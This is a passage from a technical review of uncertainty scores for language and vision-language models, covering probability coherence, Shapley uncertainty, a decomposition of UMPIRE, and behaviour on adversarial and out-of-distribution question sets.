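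The effect of rewording grew with size among the Llama models, from 0.25 with 1 billion parameters to 0.63 with 70 billion. (The paper at one point describes smaller models as more sensitive, but its table shows the opposite.) These figures are larger than the 0.163 above partly because this test used about six wordings of each fact and took the spread among them. The standard deviation between wordings is a fairer measure. Sampling noise can account for a standard deviation of at most about 0.125, and seven of the nine models exceeded that, so wording does affect them.

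Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step cut its average distance from the product from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed its sensitivity to wording. Improving one kind of coherence therefore doesn't necessarily improve another. *OptimismBench* (2026) found a similar contrast in five newer models. In English, they gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone on only 0% to 10% of items, but broke a law about how a probability should change with a dose on 28% to 33%.

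Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests the law of total probability, which avoids the problem with *Jaws* because it adds up every possible first step. In one item, the model reads conflicting reports about whether a factory will close and has to judge whether one of the newspapers is careful. The correct probabilities are:

P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

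0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374

Potash asked seven recent models for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the one computed from the parts. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, which is small enough for many uses, but other models had larger gaps.

Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting incoherence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of 0.26, or about 6.5 percentage points near 50%. After correcting for variation between wordings, the gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini.

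### Whether a score that only flags errors needs these laws

Matta and colleagues argue that a score has to be coherent to be useful, because numbers that break the laws of probability have no consistent meaning as probabilities. But in their own results, agreement had by far the best AUROC despite its violations, which suggests that a score doesn't have to be coherent to be useful for ranking. EigenScore and UMPIRE aren't probabilities, so the sum and product laws don't apply to them.

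The other two laws concern only order and equality, so they apply to a score on any scale. Squaring every confidence would break the sum law, but it would not change whether an implied question gets at least as much confidence as the question that implies it, or whether two wordings of a question get the same confidence. These two laws matter even if the score is only used to flag errors. If rewording a question moves its score across the threshold, the system's decision depends on how the user phrased it. An AUROC computed from one wording of each question won't show this problem.

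A system that checks claims also needs confidences that obey the law about negations. With first-word probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of Li and colleagues' 480 pairs, so a system that rejected every claim with a probability below 0.5 would have rejected both statements in those pairs. The product law matters when a system combines confidences. If an agent is 90% confident in each of five steps, given that the earlier ones succeeded, its confidence in the whole task should be about 59%. If it also states 90% for the whole task, the task passes an 80% threshold when the developer uses the stated confidence but fails when the developer multiplies the confidences for the steps.

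Incoherence can also be a sign of error. In all seven of Potash's models, questions with larger gaps had larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. But the gap can be measured without knowing the right answers, so it can serve as an uncertainty score, though measuring it takes several extra questions. Neighbourhood consistency similarly treats changes in the answer under rewording as evidence of uncertainty.

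More coherent models also tend to forecast better. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found a similar relationship using ten logical checks, but forcing forecasts to be more coherent didn't make them more accurate.

This is compatible with the result about proper scoring rules, which guarantees a lower total error over a set of related forecasts but not a lower error on any particular one. For example, changing 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.45 makes the first forecast worse if the first statement is true. Coherence may therefore help identify good forecasters, even if enforcing it does not make a forecaster good.

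### Requirements on a formula: Shapley uncertainty

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, propose requirements of a different kind. They concern how a score computed from several sampled answers should change when one of those answers is replaced:

- Duplicates: replacing an answer with a copy of the one that contributes least to the uncertainty should not raise the score.
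- New answers: replacing an answer with one unrelated to all the others should not lower the score.
- Consistency between parts and whole: if the replacement adds more uncertainty than the original did, whichever of the other answers it is combined with, the total should rise.

Zhu and colleagues' score is meant to improve on semantic entropy, which treats two answers as either the same or different. Suppose a model asked who wrote the "Queen of the Night" aria usually answers "Mozart" but sometimes names someone else. Semantic entropy is the same whether the other name is Beethoven or Leonardo da Vinci. Zhu and colleagues want a lower score for Beethoven because he was also a composer. It isn't obvious that this helps to detect errors, since both names are equally wrong.

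To compute the score, a second language model estimates how likely each sampled answer is to imply each of the others. The average of the two directions gives a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair, which the method converts into a correlation:

correlation = 0.5 × e^(−(1 − similarity)² / 2)

It then treats the answers as normally distributed variables with these correlations and computes their joint entropy, *h*. It divides this entropy among the answers using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each answer's share is the entropy it adds when the answers are included one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The score is the sum of the shares.

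This last step has no effect on the score, because Shapley shares always add up to the total being shared. With two answers:

share of answer 1 = ½ × h(1) + ½ × [h(1 and 2) − h(2)]

share of answer 2 = ½ × h(2) + ½ × [h(1 and 2) − h(1)]

sum = h(1 and 2)

Zhu and colleagues reject the joint entropy as a score because it falls to minus infinity whenever two answers are perfectly correlated, which hides any uncertainty among the rest. They say the joint entropy fails the first two requirements and their own score meets all three. These claims can't both be right, because the joint entropy and their score are the same number. For a fixed number of answers, the score depends only on the logarithm of a determinant, as EigenScore does, but it compares the answers' text instead of the model's activations.

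In practice, the conversion formula prevents the infinite values. It gives two identical answers a correlation of 0.5 and two unrelated answers a correlation of 0.30. The first two requirements are defined for correlations of exactly 1 and 0. The formula never produces these values for two sampled answers, so the requirements don't constrain the score as computed.

A formula could meet all three requirements and still detect errors poorly. The requirements concern only how the answers relate to one another, not whether they are right, so a mathematician can check them without data. An error that the model repeats in every sample would still get the lowest possible uncertainty score. The requirements can rule out absurd behaviour, such as a score that rises when answers become more alike, but only a test with correctness labels can show how well a score detects errors.

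The results of such tests were mixed. Across six combinations of model and task, where the tasks were answering questions about passages and translating from French, Shapley uncertainty had an average AUROC of 0.755, against 0.706 for the next best score and 0.582 for semantic entropy. In a larger comparison, with six models and four sets of questions, it came first in only 8 of 24 cases, and its average AUROC was 0.797, the same as semantic entropy's.

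## How the construction of a score decides which tests it passes

The formula behind a score can make it good at ranking and poor at scale, or the reverse. These are the averages that Lau and colleagues report for their five sets of image questions, with the ECE computed after min-max scaling:

| Score | AUROC | CPC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.677 | 0.765 | 0.090 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.636 | 0.194 |
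| UMPIRE | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.070 |

Semantic entropy ranks answers much better than length-normalised entropy, but its values follow the error rate less closely and its ECE is twice as large.

Much of the gap in average CPC comes from semantic entropy's very low value on OKVQA. Without that dataset, length-normalised entropy would average 0.777 and semantic entropy 0.723.

The pattern does recur with longer answers, though. Lau and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that reasons before it answers. On MathVista, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than length-normalised entropy (0.719 against 0.702) but a lower CPC (0.746 against 0.847). On computer science questions from MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with pictures, both scores had AUROCs of about 0.66, but the CPC was 0.07 for semantic entropy and 0.56 for length-normalised entropy.

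### Why entropy over meanings scales badly

The logarithm in the definition of entropy is part of the cause. Suppose a model's samples are spread evenly over several meanings, each equally likely to be the right one.

| Equally likely meanings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
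| Entropy after min-max scaling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each doubling of the number of equally likely meanings adds the same amount to the entropy but less and less to the risk. A question with two equally likely meanings gets a scaled score of 0.25, even though half of its answers are wrong. But the correlation between entropy and risk across these five cases is still 0.93, so the logarithm alone doesn't explain a CPC as low as 0.636.

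Rare answers may distort the score more. Shi, Yue and colleagues criticise the discrete variant of semantic entropy in *Not All Inconsistency Is Equal* because the number of groups largely determines its value. If 46 of 50 samples give one answer and the other four all give a second one, the entropy is 0.28. If those four samples instead give four different answers, it rises to 0.39, a 40% increase, although the main answer's share is unchanged. A second language model that wrongly splits one meaning into several groups would have the same effect.

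Entropy over meanings doesn't always scale this badly. VL-Uncertainty also uses it, but varies the picture and the question when sampling. On OKVQA, it had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy (0.674 against 0.709) but a much higher CPC (0.742 against 0.288). A score's performance therefore depends on how the samples are produced as well as on the formula applied to them.

### Taking UMPIRE apart

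UMPIRE compares sampled answers by their activation vectors, without grouping the answers or taking the logarithm of their probabilities. For each of *k* answers, it takes the last layer's activation vector at the token that ends the answer and scales it to length 1. It then makes a *k*-by-*k* table, G, of the cosines between these vectors. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

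The method also gives each answer a stretching factor based on its probability *p*:

c = e^(a × (1 − p))

An improbable answer gets a larger factor. The number *a* is the same for every question in a test set. If C is a table with these factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is:

V = (1/2k) × ln det[C × (G + ε × I) × C]

Here I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ε is a small jitter like the one in EigenScore. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the stretched vectors span. This volume is larger when the vectors are longer or point in more varied directions. Lau and colleagues took the idea from determinantal point processes, a method for choosing items that are both good and varied. In UMPIRE, answers to which the model assigns low probability take the place of good items.

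The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so C can be taken out:

ln det[C × (G + ε × I) × C] = ln det(G + ε × I) + 2 × ln det C

ln det C = a × sum of (1 − p) over the answers

Dividing by 2k gives:

V = U + a × Q

U = (1/2k) × ln det(G + ε × I)

Q = average of (1 − p) over the answers

The stretched volume is the sum of U, which measures the spread of the answers' vectors, and Q, the model's average doubt. Because the two are added, neither changes the effect of the other.

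### A case with two samples

If the vectors of two answers have cosine *c* and the jitter is negligible, the determinant is 1 − c² and U is ¼ × ln(1 − c²). The table uses a = 1. The probabilities are length-normalised, because the raw probabilities of two different answers can't both be 0.9.

| The two answers | Cosine | Probability of each | U | Q | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar and improbable | 0.99 | 0.2 | −0.98 | 0.8 | −0.18 |
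| Dissimilar and probable | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Similar and probable | 0.99 | 0.9 | −0.98 | 0.1 | −0.88 |

U alone doesn't separate the first case from the third, and Q alone doesn't separate the second from the third. Their sum is much higher for both doubtful cases than for the safe one.

Lau and colleagues give a real example of each doubtful case. In the first, the model wrongly answers a counting question with "10". Its samples include "6", "7" and "8", whose vectors lie close together because all are numbers. U is therefore low, but Q is high because the probability is spread over many numbers. The second is the "No Littering" sign, where the high probability of "Parking" makes Q low but the varied samples raise U.

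Lau and colleagues conclude that U and Q have no blind spots in common. The counting example supports this better than the sign example does. UMPIRE normally uses raw probabilities, and if "Parking" had a raw probability of 0.9, about nine samples in ten would be "Parking". With ten samples, unrelated vectors and a jitter of 0.00000001, U would be −7.3, on a scale from −8.2 for ten identical answers to 0 for ten unrelated ones. Both terms would indicate little doubt. Lau and colleagues also prove that a low Q limits how varied the answers can be. U can therefore correct for overconfidence in Q only when the confidence is moderate or the probabilities are length-normalised.

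### Q estimates the chance that two samples differ

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two independent samples are the same with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they differ with probability 0.62. Q comes to the same figure on average, because half the samples contribute 0.5, three in ten contribute 0.7, and two in ten contribute 0.8:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62

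In general, the expected value of Q is the quadratic entropy, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Rare answers hardly affect it. In the earlier case with 50 samples, the quadratic entropy rises only from 0.147 to 0.152 if the four stray samples give four different answers instead of the same one.

If a model's probabilities are accurate, an answer with probability *p* is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so Q also estimates the chance that a randomly sampled answer is wrong. For the equally likely meanings above, with one wording each, Q would equal the risk exactly, at 0, 0.50, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94. The graded answer is usually the most probable one, so its risk is somewhat lower, 0.5 rather than 0.62 in the example with A, B and C.

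Real probabilities are less accurate than this, and Q counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It's Paris", Q is 0.5 even though both answers name the same city.

Q also matches the quadratic entropy only if the probabilities come from the distribution that produced the samples. Lau and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens when sampling. Suppose the model's original probabilities for three one-word answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and sampling excludes the last. Two samples then differ 44% of the time, so the quadratic entropy is 0.44, but averaging one minus the original probability over the samples gives 0.50.

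### U depends heavily on exact repetition

Lau and colleagues add U to separate disagreement in meaning from mere differences in wording. How well it does so depends on the jitter. The same text after the same question should give the same vector, so repeated answers have a cosine of 1, and only the jitter keeps their determinant above zero. These are the values of U for two answers:

| Jitter | Identical text | Reworded (cosine 0.99) | Dissimilar (cosine 0.2) |
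|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1.55 | −0.96 | −0.01 |
| 0.00000001 | −4.43 | −0.98 | −0.01 |

With the smaller jitter, U rises more than three times as much from identical to reworded answers as from reworded to dissimilar ones. U would therefore respond more to whether the model repeated itself word for word than to what the answers mean. With fifty samples, each repeat replaced by an unrelated answer adds roughly 0.18 to U, so for short answers U is close to a count of the different answers. Lau and colleagues give the smaller value only for EigenScore and don't state the jitter they used for UMPIRE.

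*Semantic Volume* (2025) already applies the formula for U to answers, and to questions to detect ambiguous ones. It first projects the vectors into fewer dimensions, and it uses a small labelled set to choose a threshold. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) warns that imperfect vectors may make such scores unreliable.

This happens because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of the table of cosines. An error in the vectors moves each eigenvalue by a limited amount, but the logarithm magnifies changes to the small ones. Adding 0.01 to an eigenvalue of 5 changes its logarithm by 0.002, while adding it to an eigenvalue of 0.0001 changes the logarithm by 4.6. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* addresses this problem by training a classifier on the whole pattern of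 eigenvalues, which requires labels that UMPIRE doesn't need.

### What each part contributes

Lau and colleagues tested the two parts separately on all eight test sets, including two of audio and one of video. The usual version of UMPIRE sets *a* without labels, and a second version tunes it on a small labelled set.

| Score | AUROC | CPC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| U alone | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.230 |
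| Q alone | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.071 |
| UMPIRE, *a* set without labels | 0.812 | 0.904 | 0.062 |
| UMPIRE, *a* tuned with labels | 0.812 | 0.917 | 0.048 |

Q alone ranks answers as well as UMPIRE does. Adding U raises the CPC by 0.06 but doesn't change the AUROC, so U improves only the score's scale. Someone who just wants to flag the most doubtful answers could drop U, and would then need the model's token probabilities but not its activations.

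The benefit to the scale is uneven. Video questions, where CPC rises from 0.577 to 0.778, supply about two fifths of the total gain in CPC. On VQA-RAD the CPC falls from 0.844 to 0.808, though chance could explain that with only nine answers per group. ECE improves on five test sets and worsens on three:

| Test set | ECE, Q alone | ECE, UMPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| OKVQA | 0.127 | 0.045 |
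| AdVQA | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| MathVista | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| VidMME (video) | 0.071 | 0.126 |

U alone has an ECE above 0.3 on each of the last three sets, and adding it to Q introduces some of that error. The model also makes many mistakes on these sets. A user who expects a high base error rate and has no labels might get better probabilities from Q alone.

A likely reason why U straightens the relationship is that Q can't exceed 1. Ten equally likely answers give a Q of 0.90 and fifty give 0.98, so hard questions crowd together at the top of the scale. With fifty samples and the smaller jitter, U is about −7.2 for ten equally likely answers and 0 if all fifty samples are unrelated, so adding U spreads the hard questions out. This would also fit the large gain on the video questions, most of which the model got wrong.

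Lau and colleagues offer a statistical test as further evidence that U carries information Q lacks. They fitted one S-shaped curve to predict correctness from Q alone and another to predict it from Q and U together. The second fitted significantly better on all five image sets. But U could improve the fit without adding information. If U were just a nonlinear function of Q, including it could still correct the shape of the curve. The unchanged AUROC suggests that much of the improvement comes from this correction.

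The weight *a* matters in a similar way. On AdVQA, AUROC stayed nearly flat once *a* was large enough for Q to have a substantial effect, while CPC and ECE were best at an intermediate value. Setting *a* without labels came close to that optimum and needs few questions. On VQAv2, using 1% of the questions instead of 10% raised the ECE only from 0.038 to 0.040.

### When another model computes the score

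The division of labour between U and Q also explains why UMPIRE loses its scale when a stand-in model computes it. These are some of the results that Lau and colleagues obtained when other models scored LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers to VQAv2 questions, with the ECE after min-max scaling:

| Model that computes the score | UMPIRE: AUROC / ECE | U alone: AUROC / ECE | Q alone: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
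| LLaVA-1.5-13B itself | 0.876 / 0.026 | 0.863 / 0.038 | 0.876 / 0.065 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.875 / 0.028 | 0.859 / 0.039 | 0.875 / 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.863 / 0.112 | 0.861 / 0.039 | 0.836 / 0.297 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.843 / 0.130 | 0.860 / 0.042 | 0.803 / 0.379 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.840 / 0.206 | 0.863 / 0.044 | 0.724 / 0.560 |

With BakLLaVA, UMPIRE's AUROC falls by only 0.036, but its ECE becomes eight times as large. U hardly changes, so the worse results come from Q.

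When one model produces the samples and another supplies the probabilities, Q no longer estimates the chance that two samples from the same model differ. It estimates the chance that a sample from the first model differs from a sample from the second:

expected Q = 1 − sum over answers of P(answer, first model) × P(answer, second model)

Suppose the first model answers "bus" with probability 0.9 and "coach" with probability 0.1. Q is 0.18 when computed with the model's own probabilities. If the stand-in reverses these probabilities, Q is 0.82, and an answer the first model is sure of appears very doubtful. A stand-in that prefers full sentences would have a similar effect, because it would give every one-word answer a low probability.

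Lau and colleagues explain the stability of U by citing evidence that capable models learn similar representations. Repetition offers a simpler explanation. Two identical answers have identical vectors in any model, so if U is mostly a count of distinct answers, it will be much the same whichever model computes it. Comparing the stand-ins on answers that never repeat word for word would help decide between these explanations.

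With BakLLaVA, U by itself beats UMPIRE on both ranking (AUROC) and scale (ECE). Across the six stand-ins tested, U has the better ECE with five and the better AUROC with four. Adding Q improves both measures only with the smaller LLaVA, a close relative of the model under test. U by itself is therefore probably the better choice for a user who has no labels and needs a stand-in from another family. A user with labels could instead apply Platt scaling, which reduced the ECE with BakLLaVA from 0.206 to 0.040.

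The best stand-in can also depend on whether the test is ranking or linearity. For GPT-4o's answers on VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave a better AUROC than Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (0.890 vs. 0.839) but a worse CPC (0.904 vs. 0.943).

### The guarantee that more samples reduce ranking errors

Lau and colleagues prove a limit on how often chance in the sampling puts two questions in the wrong order. Suppose one question has the higher expected score, by a gap of Δ. The probability that its measured score is no higher than the other's is at most:

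4 × e^(−k × Δ² / (2 × L²)), where L = a + ½ × ln(1 + 1/ε)

Replacing a single sample changes Q by at most 1/k and U by at most ln(1 + 1/ε)/(2k), so it changes the score by at most L/k. The proof then uses a standard inequality to limit how much the score can differ from its expected value.

Lau and colleagues use the result to support UMPIRE's ranking with modest numbers of samples, but it is very weak if the jitter is small. With a jitter of 0.00000001 and a = 0, which leaves only U, L is 9.2. For fifty samples and a gap of 1, the limit on the probability of an error is then 2.98. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem gives no assurance in this case. Bringing the limit below 1 would take about 236 samples, and bringing it below 0.05 would take about 744. A jitter of 0.001 would lower the limit for fifty samples to 0.49, which is informative but still allows an error in nearly half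 of cases.

A further difficulty is that the gap itself can depend on the number of samples. Once a model has produced all its likely answers, further samples are repeats, and U sinks towards its minimum for every question. Take one question with two equally likely answers and another with ten, all unrelated, and the smaller jitter:

| Samples | U, two answers | U, ten answers | Gap | Limit on ranking errors, U alone |
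|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −8.78 | −7.21 | 1.57 | 1.9 |
| 500 | −9.16 | −8.99 | 0.18 | 3.7 |

Ten times as many samples make the guarantee worse. The actual ranking need not suffer, because the random variation in U shrinks too.

Q does better because its expected value, 0.5 for the first question and 0.9 for the second, doesn't depend on the number of samples. Setting a = 8 makes the two terms about equal in size for the second question at fifty samples. The limit then falls from 0.59 with fifty samples to 0.0003 with 500. Any useful guarantee UMPIRE has for large numbers of samples therefore comes from Q.

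UMPIRE's measured AUROC on VQAv2 is better evidence that a few samples are enough, because it rose only slightly between two samples and fifty. The theorem also covers only the randomness in sampling. If a model repeats the same wrong answer every time and gives varied answers to a question it gets right, the wrong answer has the lower expected uncertainty score, and taking more samples only makes this misranking more likely.

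## Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

Adversarial questions, which are chosen or altered to cause mistakes, can affect an uncertainty score differently from out-of-distribution questions, which differ from a model's training data. Papers often group the two, but this difference is why *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out separate tests for altered prompts, ambiguous questions and unfamiliar subjects.

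### Two sets of hard questions

AdVQA is the usual source of adversarial questions about pictures. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. People wrote questions about a picture until the model that won a 2020 competition got one wrong, which took about five tries and just under four minutes on average. Other people then confirmed that the model was wrong and that answering the question required the picture.

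The targeted model got about 10% of the resulting questions right. Other models of the time got 25% to 34%, and people got 88% to 91%. A second model with the same design as the target, but trained from a different random start, got 26%, so some of the questions exploited quirks of a single model. Lau and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, which didn't exist when people wrote the questions, so for that model AdVQA is a set of hard questions rather than an attack.

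OK-VQA is the usual out-of-distribution set, but Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) built it to test outside knowledge. One question asks which American president is associated with the teddy bear in the image. They also removed questions whose answers came up too often, so that a model would gain less from guessing common answers.

The pictures in OKVQA, AdVQA and VQAv2 all come from the COCO collection, so only the questions are unusual. Khan and Fu call OKVQA out-of-distribution because they tested models tuned on VQAv2. OKVQA wouldn't be out-of-distribution for a model trained on its own training questions, although such a model might still lack the facts it needs.

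### When only the base error rate rises

Suppose harder questions raise the base error rate but change nothing else, so that wrong answers have the same spread of scores as before, and so do right answers. AUROC stays the same, since it doesn't depend on the base error rate. But the chance of error at a given score changes. If *e* is the base error rate, then:

odds of error at score s = e / (1 − e) × L(s)

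The odds of error are the probability of being wrong divided by the probability of being right, and L(s) is how many times more likely the score s is among wrong answers than among right ones. Multiplying the base odds by L(s) gives the odds of error for an answer with that score. If L(s) = 4, a base error rate of 0.2 gives odds of 0.25 × 4 = 1, a 50% chance of error, and a base error rate of 0.5 gives odds of 1 × 4 = 4, an 80% chance.

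The same result follows from counting. Suppose 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right answers have this score. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 40 wrong answers and 40 right ones have the score. If 500 are wrong, 100 wrong answers and 25 right ones have it.

The next table applies the formula to two hypothetical scores. Each score has five evenly spaced values, and at first each value has the same number of answers.

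| Score | Error rates, base rate 0.2 | Error rates, base rate 0.5 | AUROC, both cases | CPC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0, 0.31, 0.50, 0.63, 0.73 | 0.75 | 1 / 0.97 |
| Bent | 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.25, 0.60 | 0.04, 0.14, 0.31, 0.57, 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.98 |

If the straight score was calibrated at first, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.26. Its CPC barely changes, since the points still lie near a rising line. The bent score's CPC improves, because the higher base error rate straightens the curve. A higher CPC on a harder test set is therefore not evidence that the score has become more informative.

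This kind of scale failure is easy to repair. If the base error rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the odds of error become four times higher at every score, so a user who knows the new rate can multiply the old odds by four. With Platt scaling, this means adding log 4, or about 1.39, to the constant *c*. A modest sample of labelled answers is enough to estimate the new base error rate, but the correction works only if the two spreads of scores have stayed the same.

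### When right and wrong answers get similar scores

Ranking gets worse when the scores of right and wrong answers move closer together. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 2 points higher on average. A user sets a fixed threshold that flags 10% of right answers.

| Change | AUROC | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
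|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 76% | 10% |
| Wrong answers score 1 point lower | 0.76 | 39% | 10% |
| Right answers score 1 point higher | 0.76 | 76% | 39% |

The two changes have the same effect on AUROC, but one makes the system miss errors and the other makes it reject good answers. Khan and Fu found signs of both in BLIP, an older model with about 200 million parameters. It assigned high confidence to many wrong answers on AdVQA and low confidence to many right answers on OKVQA.

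| Share of BLIP's answers that were right | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 84% | 48% | 43% |
| Most confident tenth | 99.9% | 91% | 69% |

A higher base error rate can't explain the last column. Going from 16% wrong on VQAv2 to 57% wrong on AdVQA multiplies the odds of error by about seven. Only 0.1% of BLIP's most confident answers on VQAv2 were wrong, and multiplying those odds by seven gives an error rate of around 1%. The actual rate on AdVQA was 31%.

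Khan and Fu also report that BLIP was systematically overconfident on AdVQA after rescaling, but not on OKVQA. The overconfidence may be partly an artefact of the rescaling. They give a multiplier of 12.5 for AdVQA and about 20 for the other two sets, but their rescaled AdVQA figures are also about 20 times the raw ones. Multiplying the raw figures by 12.5 would bring average confidence within about 0.08 of accuracy at every level they list. Much of the reported overconfidence would then come from using a scale that suits easier questions, though the ranking would still be poor.

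### How five scores did on the three sets

Lau and colleagues measured AUROC and CPC on all three sets. Each cell gives the results for VQAv2, OKVQA and AdVQA, in that order.

| Score | AUROC | CPC |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.751 / 0.528 / 0.648 | 0.775 / 0.314 / 0.508 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.770 / 0.695 / 0.640 | 0.626 / 0.719 / 0.870 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.835 / 0.709 / 0.759 | 0.85 / 0.288 / 0.755 |
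| EigenScore | 0.853 / 0.736 / 0.766 | 0.939 / 0.852 / 0.892 |
| UMPIRE | 0.872 / 0.750 / 0.780 | 0.945 / 0.967 / 0.980 |

Every score separates correct from incorrect answers less well on the two harder sets, OKVQA and AdVQA, than on VQAv2. UMPIRE still does best, but at a 10% false-alarm rate it catches 37% of errors on OKVQA and 48% on AdVQA, down from 63% on VQAv2. A higher base error rate alone would not change AUROC or these detection rates, so the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers must overlap more on the harder sets.

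UMPIRE's CPC rises slightly even though its AUROC falls. Length-normalised entropy's CPC rises much more, from 0.626 to 0.870, while its AUROC drops from 0.770 to 0.640. The bent score above shows how this can happen. On an easy set, most groups have error rates near zero and only the last few rise steeply. On a harder set, the middle groups have more errors, which brings the points closer to a line. This probably explains part of the rise, because LLaVA-1.5-13B was clearly less accurate on the harder sets. UMPIRE's AURAC, which depends heavily on accuracy, was 96.7% on VQAv2 and about 81% on each of the others.

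UMPIRE's ECE was also steady, at 0.043, 0.053 and 0.042, but Lau and colleagues rescaled the scores for each set using unlabelled questions from that set. Their results suggest that a user who can collect unlabelled examples of the new questions may get reasonable probabilities. Lau and colleagues didn't test whether a scale fitted to ordinary questions works on harder ones, as it would need to if users changed what they asked without warning. A direct test would fit the scale on VQAv2 and compute the ECE on AdVQA.

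Correcting an uncertainty score can improve both ranking and calibration on unfamiliar inputs. *ChainUQ* (2026) adjusts confidence according to how consistent a model's reasoning is, and compares the result with isotonic regression on unfamiliar test sets. Both properties improved for most combinations of model and test set.

The same study reports that ranking improved more on harder sets, with a correlation of 0.71. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study counts a set as hard if isotonic regression ranks answers poorly on it, and measures the improvement from that same result. If isotonic regression does badly on a set by chance, the set will look harder and the improvement larger, so some positive correlation would appear even if difficulty made no difference.

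### Neighbourhood consistency on unfamiliar questions

Neighbourhood consistency did worst of the five scores on OKVQA. Its AUROC of 0.528 was barely better than chance, and at a 10% false-alarm rate it caught 9.5% of errors, about as many as random flagging would catch.

Its CPC is 0.314, with an even larger reported spread of 0.395. Tied scores may partly explain this spread. In Khan and Fu's experiments, the score was the share of up to five new questions that got the original answer, so it could take only six values. Splitting answers into 50 groups by score therefore puts many with equal scores into different groups, whose error rates then differ only by chance.

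After Platt scaling with labels, however, neighbourhood consistency had the lowest ECE of the five on OKVQA, at 0.017. The two results are compatible because Platt scaling turns a score with almost no information about errors into a nearly constant one, like the constant score discussed earlier.

The poor ranking is harder to explain. Khan and Fu used VQAv2 to train the small model that writes the new questions, and the model isn't given the original question. For instance, given a picture of boys with a bicycle and the answer "bicycle", it wrote "what is the boy riding?"

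This could go wrong on OKVQA in several ways, though this is conjecture. VQAv2 questions are mostly about things visible in the picture. Given the teddy bear and the answer "Teddy Roosevelt", a question writer trained on VQAv2 might generate a question about the bear's name. The model might then answer "Teddy", which would make its correct answer to the original question look unreliable. Differences in wording could also make correct answers look unreliable. BLIP chose its answers from a fixed list, but LLaVA-1.5-13B generates free text and might output "Roosevelt" one time and "Theodore Roosevelt" the next, which an exact comparison would count as a change.

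Wrong answers could also look too reliable, because rephrasing a question adds little that would change a model's answer. Given a picture of surfers and the answer "unicorns", Khan and Fu's question generator produced "what animals are in the water?" A model that had already mistaken something in the picture for unicorns might well repeat the mistake. The same could happen in one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, where models asked for the brand of an LG television answered "sony" or "samsung".

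Like neighbourhood consistency, VL-Uncertainty varies the question, but its AUROC was much higher, at 0.674 on OKVQA and 0.749 on AdVQA. Varying the question is therefore probably not the problem in itself. But VL-Uncertainty also alters the picture and groups answers by meaning, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of neighbourhood consistency lowers its AUROC.

Khan and Fu found that more consistent answers were more often right on all three datasets, although the relationship was weakest on AdVQA. A user of BLIP who can tolerate errors in 20% of accepted answers on OKVQA could accept 25% of all answers using BLIP's confidence alone. At the same error rate, the user could accept 44% of the answers that stayed the same for all five new questions.

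The 44% is a share of only the consistent answers, which make up about 40% of the set, so it comes to about 18% of all answers, fewer than with confidence alone. Consistency adds information to BLIP's confidence, but requiring perfect consistency rejects too many good answers. On AdVQA, with a limit of 40% errors, 51% of all answers were acceptable, compared with 61% of those with at least two matches and 53% of those with five.

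### Wrong answers that never change

Scores that rely on disagreement among samples can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Lau and colleagues list this as a limitation of UMPIRE, because both of its terms are low in that case.

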